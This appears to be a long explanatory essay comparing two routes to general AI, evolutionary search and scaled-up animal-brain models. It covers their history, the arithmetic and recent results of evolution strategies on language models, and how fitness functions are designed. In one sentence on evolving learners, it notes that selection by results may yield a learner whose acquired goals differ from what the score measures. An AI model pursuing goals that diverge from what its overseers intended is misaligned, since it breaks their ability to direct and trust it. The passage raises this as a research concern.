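# Evolving a general intelligence or scaling up an animal one: how the two routes would work, what they would need and how safe they would be

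## The two proposals and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. Two proposals for building one take their method from biology, in the hope of avoiding the need for a full theory of how intelligence works.

The first proposal is to run evolutionary search on a very large scale. A computer keeps a population of candidate programs or neural networks, varies them, scores each one with a rule called the fitness function, and uses the higher-scoring candidates to produce the next round. In a genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary search, each candidate is encoded as a "genome" that the computer mutates and recombines, much as reproduction does with DNA. Proponents hope that enough rounds will produce a generally intelligent candidate.

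The animal proposal is to build a model of an animal's mind and enlarge it. These models range from brain emulations, which simulate one particular brain from its measured wiring and activity, to robots and simulated agents that share only an animal's general design, such as its senses and its way of learning.

The evolutionary proposal succeeds if the search produces a generally intelligent system whose workings nobody specified. People may still choose the raw materials, the fitness function and the simulated world, but they don't need to understand how the resulting system works. For the animal proposal to succeed, the model must first behave as the animal does, including in situations its builders did not fit it to. The enlarged version must then acquire abilities that the animal never had.

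### What "general intelligence" means

The definition above is loose, as are most in the literature. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) takes general AI to be AI at least as smart as humans. He doesn't define it further because, he says, others have argued over the term at length without settling it. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) use a stricter definition in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, where a human-level system matches or exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. They add that a system is unlikely to be exactly level with humans in every domain, since software already beats people in many fields.

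Not everyone agrees that intelligence is a single property that can be measured. Many psychologists accept a general factor, *g*, that correlates with many different mental abilities in humans. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the objections that there may be no single property that deserves to be called intelligence, and that even if there is one among humans, the correlations behind it might not hold in machines. He avoids this problem by discussing particular cognitive capacities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning, and judging them by behaviour alone, without considering consciousness.

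The dispute matters more for the animal proposal than for the evolutionary one. The idea of "scaling up" a mouse assumes that mice and humans sit at different points on something like a common scale. If intelligence is instead a bundle of separate capacities, a scaled-up mouse might navigate very well and still be unable to do algebra.

### The existence proof

The main reason to take either proposal seriously is that something like it has already worked. Evolution produced human minds without foresight or any understanding of minds.

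Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, we can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. This second premise rests on the thought that if an unintelligent process produced intelligence, people using their intelligence should be able to do so much faster. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless disasters, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to stop prevents it.

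A critic can reply that evolution needed an enormously complicated history or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers answers by rewording both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise. This is tidy, but the first premise is an odd place for the disagreement, because a person can accept that evolution produced us by ordinary mechanical means, without a miracle, and still think it was a one-in-a-trillion accident.

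Shulman and Bostrom set out the premises more carefully. They state the assumption about luck separately, as the premise that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. They also point out that people have been treating two arguments as one.

The *argument from problem difficulty* is that human-level intelligence was "non-hard for evolution", so it is "not extremely difficult for engineers", who will therefore probably succeed before too long. It does not specify a method. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* starts from the same two premises and adds that we will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. Its conclusion is that genetic algorithms themselves will produce systems with human-level intelligence.

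The two arguments support quite different plans. The argument from problem difficulty is encouraging for any approach to AI. It also assumes some optimism about engineers, which needs separate support. Shulman and Bostrom point out that with enough of this optimism the appeal to evolution is unnecessary, because clever engineers could then solve even the problems that blind search finds extremely hard. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms favours evolutionary search in particular, and it depends on having enough computing power, which Shulman and Bostrom put far out of reach for a straightforward re-run of evolution. Both arguments rely on the "non-hard" premise, which is open to the objection that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, however rarely that happens.

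So if engineers reach general intelligence by some other method, that will confirm the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty without testing the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom quote a similarly limited analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, but not that aircraft should flap their wings.

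The animal proposal has a parallel argument, which Chalmers calls the emulation argument. It says that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate that machine before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. Chalmers is writing about the human brain, and the same argument applied to a mouse brain supports only an AI with the intelligence of a mouse. He also doubts that emulation is an "extendible" method, one that yields more intelligent systems as people improve it, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more accurate copy. The claim that an animal intelligence could be scaled up therefore needs separate support, and advocates have usually drawn it from evolution, citing the long line of small-brained ancestors that led to humans.

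### Early versions

Both ideas are about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) estimated that a program able to pass for human in conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, if none of their work had to be discarded. He thought a quicker method was desirable and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

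Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an intelligent experimenter can measure an advantage sooner than survival of the fittest does. The experimenter can also trace a weakness to its cause and think of a change that would cure it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

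That is evolution directed by a breeder, and much of what people now describe as evolving AI looks more like Turing's version than Darwin's. Turing also saw a drawback. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Turing had tried teaching one child machine, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a success. Fifteen years later, Fogel, Owens and Walsh, three engineers at General Dynamics in San Diego, ran the selection step on a computer. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), they worked with finite-state machines, which are among the simplest devices with a memory. Such a machine is always in one of a few states, and each incoming symbol moves it to another state and produces an output. The program altered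 a parent machine at random to get an offspring, ran both on the history so far, scored them against the goal, and kept the better one as the next parent. Their book *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* followed in 1966. The typical task was to start from a machine with five states and find one that could predict the next symbol in a sequence, such as a repeating pattern of twelve ones and zeros. The machines were tiny, but Fogel did not regard this as a toy problem, because he held that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's surroundings.

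Moravec gave the animal proposal a timetable. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimates the computing power of brains from the retina, which makes about ten million detections of edges and movement each second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He extends the comparison to whole brains, a step he calls risky, and gets about 50,000 MIPS for a rat and almost 100 million for a human.

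From these figures he projected a series of four increasingly capable kinds of robot. A robot with 5,000 MIPS and a lizard's competence would carry out simple chores, perhaps by 2010, but could not adapt. At 100,000 MIPS, a mouselike robot would learn from reward and punishment. A monkeylike robot, at 5 million MIPS, would rehearse its actions in an internal simulation of the world, and at 100 million MIPS a humanlike robot would reason abstractly. Moravec says that this path "demands no great theories or insights", because natural intelligence developed in small steps and artificial intelligence can too.

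Each rung adds new software as well as speed. The mouse has conditioning software that the lizard lacks. The monkey adds a simulator covering physical, cultural and psychological facts, which Moravec expects to occupy thousands of programmers, and the human adds a reasoning program. The animals serve mostly as units of computing power, while the software is newly designed at each rung. It is hard to see how anyone could write a simulator of other people's beliefs and feelings without a fair amount of theory.

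*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a sceptical note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had already made a related complaint. Replying to an early statement of Moravec's view, it argued that the ideas then current in AI were not guaranteed to yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It suggested that existing computers would probably be enough if someone programmed them well. Moravec's predicted dates did slip. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) predicted human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade"; twenty years later, Moravec expected cheap machines with the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

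### Clune's three paths

Clune gives the most useful modern overview of the options, distinguishing three paths to general AI. On the *manual path*, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as kinds of memory, attention mechanisms and ways of exploring. They then face what he calls the Herculean task of combining dozens or hundreds of them into a single machine. In 2019, Clune thought nearly the whole field was on this path, mostly without saying so.

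He prefers an *AI-generating algorithm*, a process that learns its own architectures, learning rules and training environments until it produces general AI. His first reason is that learned solutions keep replacing hand-made ones in machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed the visual features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. His second reason is that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth. He thought it more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain.

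The *mimic path* is the attempt to rebuild animal brains, especially the human brain, in as much detail as possible. Clune's example is Henry Markram's Blue Brain project. Clune does not expect this path to be the quickest, because it gives up the efficiency of abstraction. Even if an ordinary artificial network could do the job of a column of cortex, someone committed to mimicry would still simulate the column, using far more computation.

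The two proposals fit this map only approximately. Evolving a general intelligence is one way to build an AI-generating algorithm. Such an algorithm needs an inner loop, in which a learner learns during its own run, and an outer loop, the slow search that shapes the learner from one generation to the next. Clune objects to people calling his approach evolutionary because the outer loop can also follow gradients. Animal-style models cover more than the mimic path. An agent that borrows general principles from neuroscience and implements them in whatever way works belongs to the manual path under Clune's definitions.

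### Four kinds of system

Comparing the finished systems requires dividing the routes slightly differently, by which parts people wrote and what process produced the rest. Chalmers names four routes to AI that closely match this division: direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation. In 2010 he doubted that direct programming would be the one to succeed, but he did not rule out any of the others.

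| Kind of system | What people supply | What fills in the rest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Goals and reasoning steps, in readable form | Very little | Herbert Gelernter's geometry-theorem prover of 1959 |
| Gradient-trained | A network architecture, training data or tasks, and an error or reward signal | Gradient descent: many small changes to the network's parameters, each in the direction that improves the signal | The large language models of 2026 |
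| Evolved | A way to encode and vary candidates, a fitness function and an environment | Variation and selection over many generations | Fogel, Owens and Walsh's finite-state machines |
| Animal-style | A model of an animal's brain, body or way of learning | Measurements of the animal, and whatever the model learns for itself | The Blue Brain project |

Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure of the frontier models of 2026, and gradient descent sets the parameters, largely on text that people wrote and then on tasks with a reward signal. These models therefore differ both from hand-designed systems, whose reasoning steps people write out, and from systems whose parameters are set by selection among random variants.

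These systems are harder to place among Clune's paths. People still design the architecture, the learning algorithm and much of the training material, which by Clune's account makes them products of the manual path. But they did not need hundreds of separately engineered faculties. Researchers combined a handful of the components on his list, such as attention, skip connections and normalisation, in one fairly uniform network, which acquired its abilities through training. Clune had allowed for something like this, writing that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, and that a system which learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like the work of an AI-generating algorithm.

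The success of language models supports the general bet on learning over hand design, but it is weaker evidence for the evolutionary proposal than it may appear. A language model learns from text written by minds that evolution had already produced, and an evolutionary search that starts from nothing has no such text to draw on.

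## How evolutionary search works and what it costs as it grows

An evolutionary search uses only one piece of information about each candidate, its score. The score measures how well the whole candidate did but doesn't show which parts to change, so the search needs more computation as candidates grow.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

In a genetic algorithm, the genome is usually a string of bits or numbers. With a population of 1,000, one generation looks like this:

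```
for each of the 1,000 genomes:
    build the candidate that the genome encodes
    run it on the task and record its score
copy the 10 best genomes unchanged into the next population
until the next population holds 1,000 genomes:
    pick two parents, favouring high scores
    child = parent A's genes up to a random point, then parent B's
    alter each gene of the child with a small probability
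    add the child to the next population
```

A common way to pick parents is to draw a few genomes at random and take the best of them. Drawing more genomes makes selection stronger. If selection is too strong, the population soon consists of near-copies of one genome, and recombining them produces almost nothing new. If selection is too weak, good genes spread slowly and mutation damages them.

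Crossover, which combines two parents' genes, helps when different stretches of the genome do separate jobs, because half of one good solution then still works with half of another. It works badly on the weights of a neural network (the numbers that set the strength of its connections). Two networks can solve the same task with their internal units in a different order, so a child with half the weights of each may inherit neither solution.

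Scoring the genomes takes nearly all the computation. A thousand genomes over a thousand generations require a million runs of the task, and each run yields one number. If the program only keeps the better half of the population, it gets at most one bit of information from each run, which is whether to keep or discard that genome. That can be enough for a short genome, but a large neural network has billions of weights to set.

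### Estimating a slope from random trials

Evolution strategies get more out of each score. They began as something even simpler than a genetic algorithm. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trace them to Ingo Rechenberg's version of 1965, which compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, much as Fogel, Owens and Walsh did. The version that researchers now use on neural networks keeps no offspring at all. It scores many random changes to one set of parameters, then moves the parameters by a weighted average of those changes:

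g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the list of the network's d parameters, and n is the number of trials. For trial i, the program draws εᵢ, a list of d random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small number σ sets the size of the change, and F(θ + σεᵢ) is the score of the changed network. Σ means that the n results are added up. The program then adds a small multiple of g, which has one number for each parameter, to θ.

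Changes that scored well get more weight, so the sum leans towards them. Strictly, g estimates the slope of a smoothed version of F, averaged over nearby parameters. The method can therefore work when F has jumps or is only a right-or-wrong score, where ordinary gradient descent would have no slope to follow. Programs usually subtract a baseline, such as the score at θ, from every score. The random changes average to zero, so this doesn't change the expected value of g, and it removes much of the noise.

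The remaining noise can be calculated exactly for a linear score, which has the same slope s everywhere. With the score at θ subtracted, trial i contributes (s·εᵢ)εᵢ, where s·εᵢ measures how far the random change εᵢ points uphill. This contribution averages to s. In units of the squared length of s, its variance is 2 along s and 1 in each of the other d − 1 directions, which adds up to d + 1. Averaging over n independent trials divides that total by n, so the relative squared error is (d + 1)/n. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove the same formula for a common variant that tries each random change with both a plus and a minus sign.

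With a million parameters and a thousand trials, the relative squared error is about 1,000. The noise is then about 32 times as long as the slope, and the estimate points about 88 degrees away from the true direction. Reducing the noise to the length of the slope would take about a million trials. Nudging the parameters one at a time would take about as many, a million and one, and for a linear score would give the exact slope. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, gets the exact slope from one pass forwards through the network and one pass back, because it works through the network's internal calculations step by step, whereas evolution strategies use only the score.

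### From millions of parameters to billions

For years this arithmetic limited evolution strategies to fairly small networks. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), Tim Salimans and colleagues (2017) were the first to scale them up to deep learning. On control tasks and games, evolution strategies did about as well as reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, but they needed more experience. Their great practical advantage was that they spread easily over many computers, because each machine can regenerate the others' random changes from shared seeds and the machines need only exchange scores.

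In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover to evolve deep networks with up to about four million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues report that Salimans and colleagues used 10,000 trials for each update, while Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440. By either account, training networks with at most a few million parameters took more than a thousand trials per update, which gave little reason to expect that a few dozen could tune a network with billions.

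Qiu and colleagues used 30 trials per round to tune every weight in language models that had already gone through ordinary training. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the task was a number puzzle called Countdown. A typical problem is to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each trial, the program added noise to all the weights, recorded the reward for the altered model's answer and removed the noise. After 30 trials, it moved the weights by the reward-weighted average of the noise. The models always gave their most probable output, so any difference in reward came from the change in weights.

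Evolution strategies were compared with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that follow gradients. GRPO, which is standard for language models, has the model write several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Given the same number of puzzle evaluations, evolution strategies scored higher than both methods on all seven models. They raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 31.2% correct to 66.8%, while the best gradient method reached 55.1%. They raised a model with half a billion parameters from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the gradient methods barely changed its score.

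Those margins are probably larger than we should expect elsewhere. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a newer 4-billion-parameter model and four tasks, including Countdown. After 100 updates, evolution strategies were well behind on chemistry questions. After 300, they led on all four tasks, but only by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. There now seems to be good evidence that evolution strategies roughly match gradient methods, at least for this kind of tuning, but the evidence that they are much better comes from one puzzle and one set of comparisons.

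Hardware limits were part of the reason for using only thirty trials. Giving each trial its own random change means generating and moving a random number for every weight in the model. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with a method they call EGGROLL. A layer of a network stores its weights in a matrix, W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary trial needs nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers, a and b. Multiplying every entry of a by every entry of b would give a full matrix of changes, but the program never has to write that matrix out. It computes Wx, the layer's ordinary response to an input x, with fast arithmetic that all the trials share, and uses a and b to add a small correction for each trial.

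Each of these changes has "rank one", meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. The update is the sum of many such changes, so it isn't limited to rank one. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a matrix of this size, with a linear score, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the error. Sarkar and colleagues report speeds up to 91% of what the hardware achieves when it only runs the model, and a hundredfold gain over the naive method at large population sizes. Using 32 graphics processors for 12 hours, they raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one.

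The newest results show faster progress in the same training time. EGGROLL normally tests each random change twice, once adding it and once subtracting it. Kaya and Hashemi test each change once and compare its score with the average of the other trials. In about 29 hours, their version completed about 523 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with EGGROLL's 200, and scored 52.8% instead of 44.7% on a set of mathematics problems. Both methods are evolution strategies, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform against backpropagation.

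### Why thirty trials can be enough

For 7 billion parameters and 30 trials, the error formula gives noise about 15,000 times as long as the slope. *Hyper-ES* (2026) likewise notes that in a model of this size, nearly every random change is close to perpendicular to the useful direction. It therefore limits the search to a few directions built from descent directions, but the methods above succeed in the full space.

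Part of the explanation is that the formula describes one update, and training takes hundreds. Dailey and colleagues split each update into a part along the slope and a part at right angles to it. The part along the slope is tiny, but it points the same way each time as long as the slope holds steady, so it grows in proportion to the number of updates. The part at right angles is noise that points in a new direction each time, so it grows only with the square root of that number. After 500 updates, that would cut the ratio from 15,000 to about 700, but the model would still have moved almost entirely in irrelevant directions.

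So the irrelevant movement has to be nearly harmless, and measurements of the weights suggest that it is. If the movement is a random walk, its length after T updates should be about α√(dT/n), where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and n the number of trials. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used (α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion and n = 30), the formula gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84 on the same four tasks. Evolutionary search moved them about ninety times as far, and the resulting model did the tasks about as well.

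The wandering still has side effects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge that was not part of the tuning, the model that Hoy and colleagues tuned by evolution strategies fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model rose slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. When Hoy and colleagues ran 300 updates on each task instead of 100, the evolution strategies model got noticeably worse at the tasks it had learned first.

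Dailey and colleagues tracked how many of the 30 altered models beat their parent in each round. Partway through training, the number fell to about zero and stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. They saw this in two families of language model and in a small image classifier with 60,000 parameters that started from random weights.

With the paper's settings, each trial is far enough from the parent to damage the model. But each change consists of billions of independent random numbers, so all the changes have almost exactly the same length and do roughly the same amount of damage. Subtracting the average score cancels this shared damage and leaves the differences between trials, which still reflect whether a change leaned toward higher or lower scores. The parent then takes a much shorter step, because averaging the 30 changes cancels most of their noise. With these settings, the step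 is about eleven times shorter than a trial's change. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, as it does near a smooth peak in the score, the step does less than a hundredth of the damage that a trial does.

Dailey and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. First, they reduced σ to between a tenth and a quarter of its usual value. This produced offspring that beat their parent, but training made much less progress because noise hid the differences between trials. Second, they followed only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the length of a normal step. This worked, but not as well as using the average of all 30.

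In these programs, no fitter variant survives and reproduces, and in many rounds there is no fitter variant at all. At scale, they work more like gradient descent with a very noisy estimate of the gradient than like natural selection. Their success is good evidence that one can tune a big network without backpropagation, but much weaker evidence that Darwinian variation and selection scale to billions of parameters.

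### What the pretrained model contributes

Small populations also suffice because the search starts from a trained language model, which already has most of the skills that a task like Countdown requires. Tuning mainly brings them out. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is related to the low "intrinsic dimension" of such models, meaning that a good solution to a new task can usually be reached by moving in a small number of directions from the starting point. Hoy and colleagues cite related work which found that the score curves sharply in only a few directions. A random walk in the billions of other directions does little damage.

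The good region is small, though. In tests on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Kaya and Hashemi found that making the random changes four times larger cut the average reward by 70 to 100%. The method searches very close to a model that gradient descent has already found.

The best evidence of how much a pretrained model's head start helps comes from Sarkar and colleagues, who trained a small language model from random weights. It had six layers of width 256 and used 8-bit integer arithmetic, and they varied the number of trials per update from 2 to 1,048,576. With two trials, the model did badly. With the most trials, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step. I would not read much into this small win, because the two networks had different designs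 and the baseline used a plain form of gradient descent. The difference in compute is more informative, as the evolutionary run used around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Thirty trials were enough to tune a pretrained model with billions of parameters, while a tiny model starting from random weights needed far more to train well.

### Weights, architectures and encodings

Up to this point the search has varied only weights. It can also vary the architecture, such as how many layers a network has and which units connect to which, or the learning rule by which the weights change with experience. Architectures are a natural target because they involve discrete choices, such as six layers or seven, with no slope to follow. But each score takes more computation, because the search has to train a network with the new architecture or learning rule before scoring it.

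The genome has to encode whatever evolution varies. A direct encoding has one gene for every feature, so a billion connections require a billion genes. An indirect encoding stores rules for building the features. A single rule such as "connect each unit to its nearest neighbours, and repeat across the sheet" can specify millions of connections, and one mutation to the rule changes all of them together. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that direct encodings will scale poorly to anything as complex as a mind, and points to early experiments in which an indirect encoding solved harder problems and did so much faster.

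Brains have to be built from a recipe because the genome is too small to list their connections. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which means the whole genome would fit in 750 megabytes, and much of that is needed for other things, such as building a liver. The brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. At one bit each, a list of them would fill 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome, and a real wiring list would also have to record which cells each synapse joins.

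The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A genome that cannot list the connections can only hold rules for growing them and later adjusting them. This helps an evolutionary search, because there is far less to get right in a genome of a few billion letters than in 10¹⁴ separate connections, and a rule that works in one patch of cortex can work in another. But rules that make millions of connections at once cannot correct them individually, so the fine detail has to come from learning.

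In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the programmer fixes the mapping from genome to creature, the fitness function and the method of reproduction in advance. Hannun thinks the most promising approach may be to let these evolve too, in what he calls meta-evolutionary algorithms. He would start from versions that already work, so that the search doesn't have to discover reproduction from scratch.

### Evolving a learner

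Besides filling in details, learning during life can make the evolutionary search easier, even though children do not inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a version of this idea in the 1890s, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a small simulation of it in 1987.

Suppose an organism has 20 connections, each either on or off, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings is useful. All the others score the same, even one with 19 of the 20 connections right, so selection can't favor organisms that are closer to the useful setting. In each generation, a population of 1,000 random organisms has about one chance in a thousand of including an organism with that setting.

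If each gene can also take a third form, "?", which leaves its connection open, an organism can guess at the open connections during its life. It makes up to 1,000 guesses and stops if it finds the right setting. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to guess from and will succeed about 62% of the time. If each gene starts as "?" with probability one half, and as on or off with probability one quarter each, a population of 1,000 will contain a successful learner about once every two generations.

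If organisms that succeed sooner leave more offspring, selection can then favour those with more correct genes, because each additional correct gene halves the number of combinations left to guess and so shortens the search. Learning has put a slope around what was an isolated spike in fitness, and evolution can climb it. The selection pressure weakens as more genes become correct, because an organism that already finds the answer within a few guesses gains little from having the last connections fixed at birth.

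The example favours learning because it assumes that an organism can recognise the right setting when it finds it, and that a thousand guesses take fewer resources than a thousand births. Both assumptions often hold for animals. Whether they hold in a computer depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a lifetime.

In Clune's AI-generating algorithms, the guessing is the inner loop and selection is the outer one. In a neural network, the outer loop can vary the architecture, initial weights or learning rule that the candidates start with. Hannun notes that in nature the outer loop ran for nearly four billion years, while a child needs only a few years to become remarkably intelligent, a ratio of about a billion to one.

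For an engineer, the computation needed for the two loops multiplies. A thousand candidates over a thousand generations is a million lifetimes, and if each one is a training run that takes a day on one processor, the total is over 2,700 processor-years. To reduce this, people test candidates on short lifetimes and small problems and hope that the ones that do best there also do best at full size. The outer loop also selects a learner only by its results, so the goals the learner acquires may differ from what the score measures.

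### Who writes the genome

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people will not build general intelligence with an outer loop like this. He accepts that a learner needs something like a genome, but thinks programmers will write it rather than evolve it. In his version of the biological analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code for training and running a system, a human lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system.

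He objects to the idea that an automated search will be the lead designer, producing a complete learner whose principles nobody understands. He is happy for a search to adjust settings inside an algorithm that people designed, such as the number of layers. One of his reasons is that people learned to fly by studying birds and aerodynamics and then building and testing machines, without using evolutionary search, and that people also invented the well-known learning algorithms. He says that even the complicated learning algorithm in AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, was written entirely by people, except perhaps for some adjustable numbers.

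His more interesting argument is that automated search works best on algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier runs in milliseconds, and no one could write down everything that distinguishes a truck from a bus. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it is simple enough for people to write because it rests on a few principles, such as following the gradient or expecting past patterns to recur. He also expects an evolved learner to run far more slowly than a designed one, because neither programmers nor their tools could optimise a program they cannot read.

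The usual reply is that search can also automate the design of learners. Hannun makes much the same case as Clune, though not in response to Byrnes. He argues that deep learning removed the need to design features by hand, and he expects evolutionary algorithms to do the same for architectures. Human researchers follow fashions and often cannot explain why one architecture beats another, so their understanding may be less of an advantage than it seems. Sarkar and colleagues list several projects that apply evolution to meta-learning, the automated improvement of learning methods. Language models can now propose the code changes too, which makes the search better directed than random mutation.

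According to Hannun, evolutionary algorithms had brought limited improvements to machine learning as of 2021. Their results in tuning architectures were mixed, and most practitioners preferred to tune by hand or with simpler kinds of search. He suspected that the encodings and fitness functions were at fault. He may be right, but someone could offer the same explanation if the approach itself did not work.

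Byrnes's argument about how much computation evolutionary search needs is sound. His argument about simplicity is weaker because it also supports the case for search. If a good learning algorithm needs only a few principles, it may be a short program, which a search has some hope of finding. People also have some hope of inventing such a program, and they may do so first because they started much earlier.

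Language models complicate his argument. A model like GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt and apply it without any change to its weights. This ability emerged from training, with gradient descent as the outer loop, and was not written into the code. Byrnes acknowledges the case in a later note but does not count it, because he doubts that this type of learning is enough for general intelligence. He thinks a general intelligence has to keep building new knowledge on what it has just worked out, as people do. If he is wrong about that, an automated search has already produced the beginnings of the right kind of learner, though that search followed gradients and programmers still wrote the genome.

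## What to select for: fitness functions and environments

An evolutionary search also needs a rule for deciding which candidates reproduce, no matter who writes the genome. For the Countdown puzzle, the rule is easy to write because a program can check the arithmetic. For general intelligence, the obvious rule of favouring the more intelligent candidates gives the search very little guidance.

### Why "select for intelligence" fails

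As Clune points out, this rule requires a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it, which scientists and philosophers have sought for centuries. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on evolutionary computation, to show what could happen if we used an IQ test. If we started with bacteria and bred from those that scored best, every bacterium would score zero, and so would every descendant until one was about as clever as a child. Researchers call a score like this sparse, and until it rose above zero, selection would be random.

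A score can also be deceptive, meaning that it draws the search into a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists. Suppose we evolve robots to get through a maze and score each one by how close it is to the exit when time runs out. Only a wall separates one dead end from the exit, so robots that drive into that dead end score almost full marks. The real route first leads away from the exit, so robots that have learned only its first half score badly and leave no offspring, and the population gets stuck in the dead end.

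Clune expects any score for general intelligence to have both faults, and he thinks deception is the worse. He argues by analogy that paying engineers for devices that heat food faster and faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

Scores are more useful when the candidates already have most of the skill, as the pretrained language models did with Countdown. When a search starts from nothing, the obvious fix is to use a graded series of tests that reward simple abilities along the way.

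### Stepping stones in digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, measured how much graded rewards contribute to the evolution of such features. They used Avida, a software world that holds 3,600 short programs that copy themselves. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and about one instruction in 400 is copied wrongly. Each new program replaces a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

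A program can speed up by doing logic on numbers from its environment. The only logical operation in the instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, but a program can build all the others out of NANDs. The experimenters rewarded nine functions and doubled the reward for each NAND a function needs. NOT needs one NAND and doubles a program's speed. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever its two inputs agree. It needs five NANDs and multiplies the speed by 32. The shortest program the experimenters wrote for it had 19 instructions.

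Every population began with identical programs that could copy themselves but do no logic. When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. The EQU-only populations tried more genomes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and they bred faster. But there are nearly 10²⁷ possible sequences of 19 instructions, so 20 million tries are few by comparison, even if many different sequences would work.

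Lenski and colleagues also tested whether evolving EQU depended on rewarding any particular simpler function. In 36 further set-ups, they withheld the reward for one or two of these functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, and the difference from the earlier 46% could have been chance. The route to EQU also varied widely, taking from 51 to 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent.

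Some of those steps lowered fitness. In the population the experimenters studied most closely, the line leading to EQU had 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed the program's ability to do NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A search that always discarded the worse candidate would have missed those three routes.

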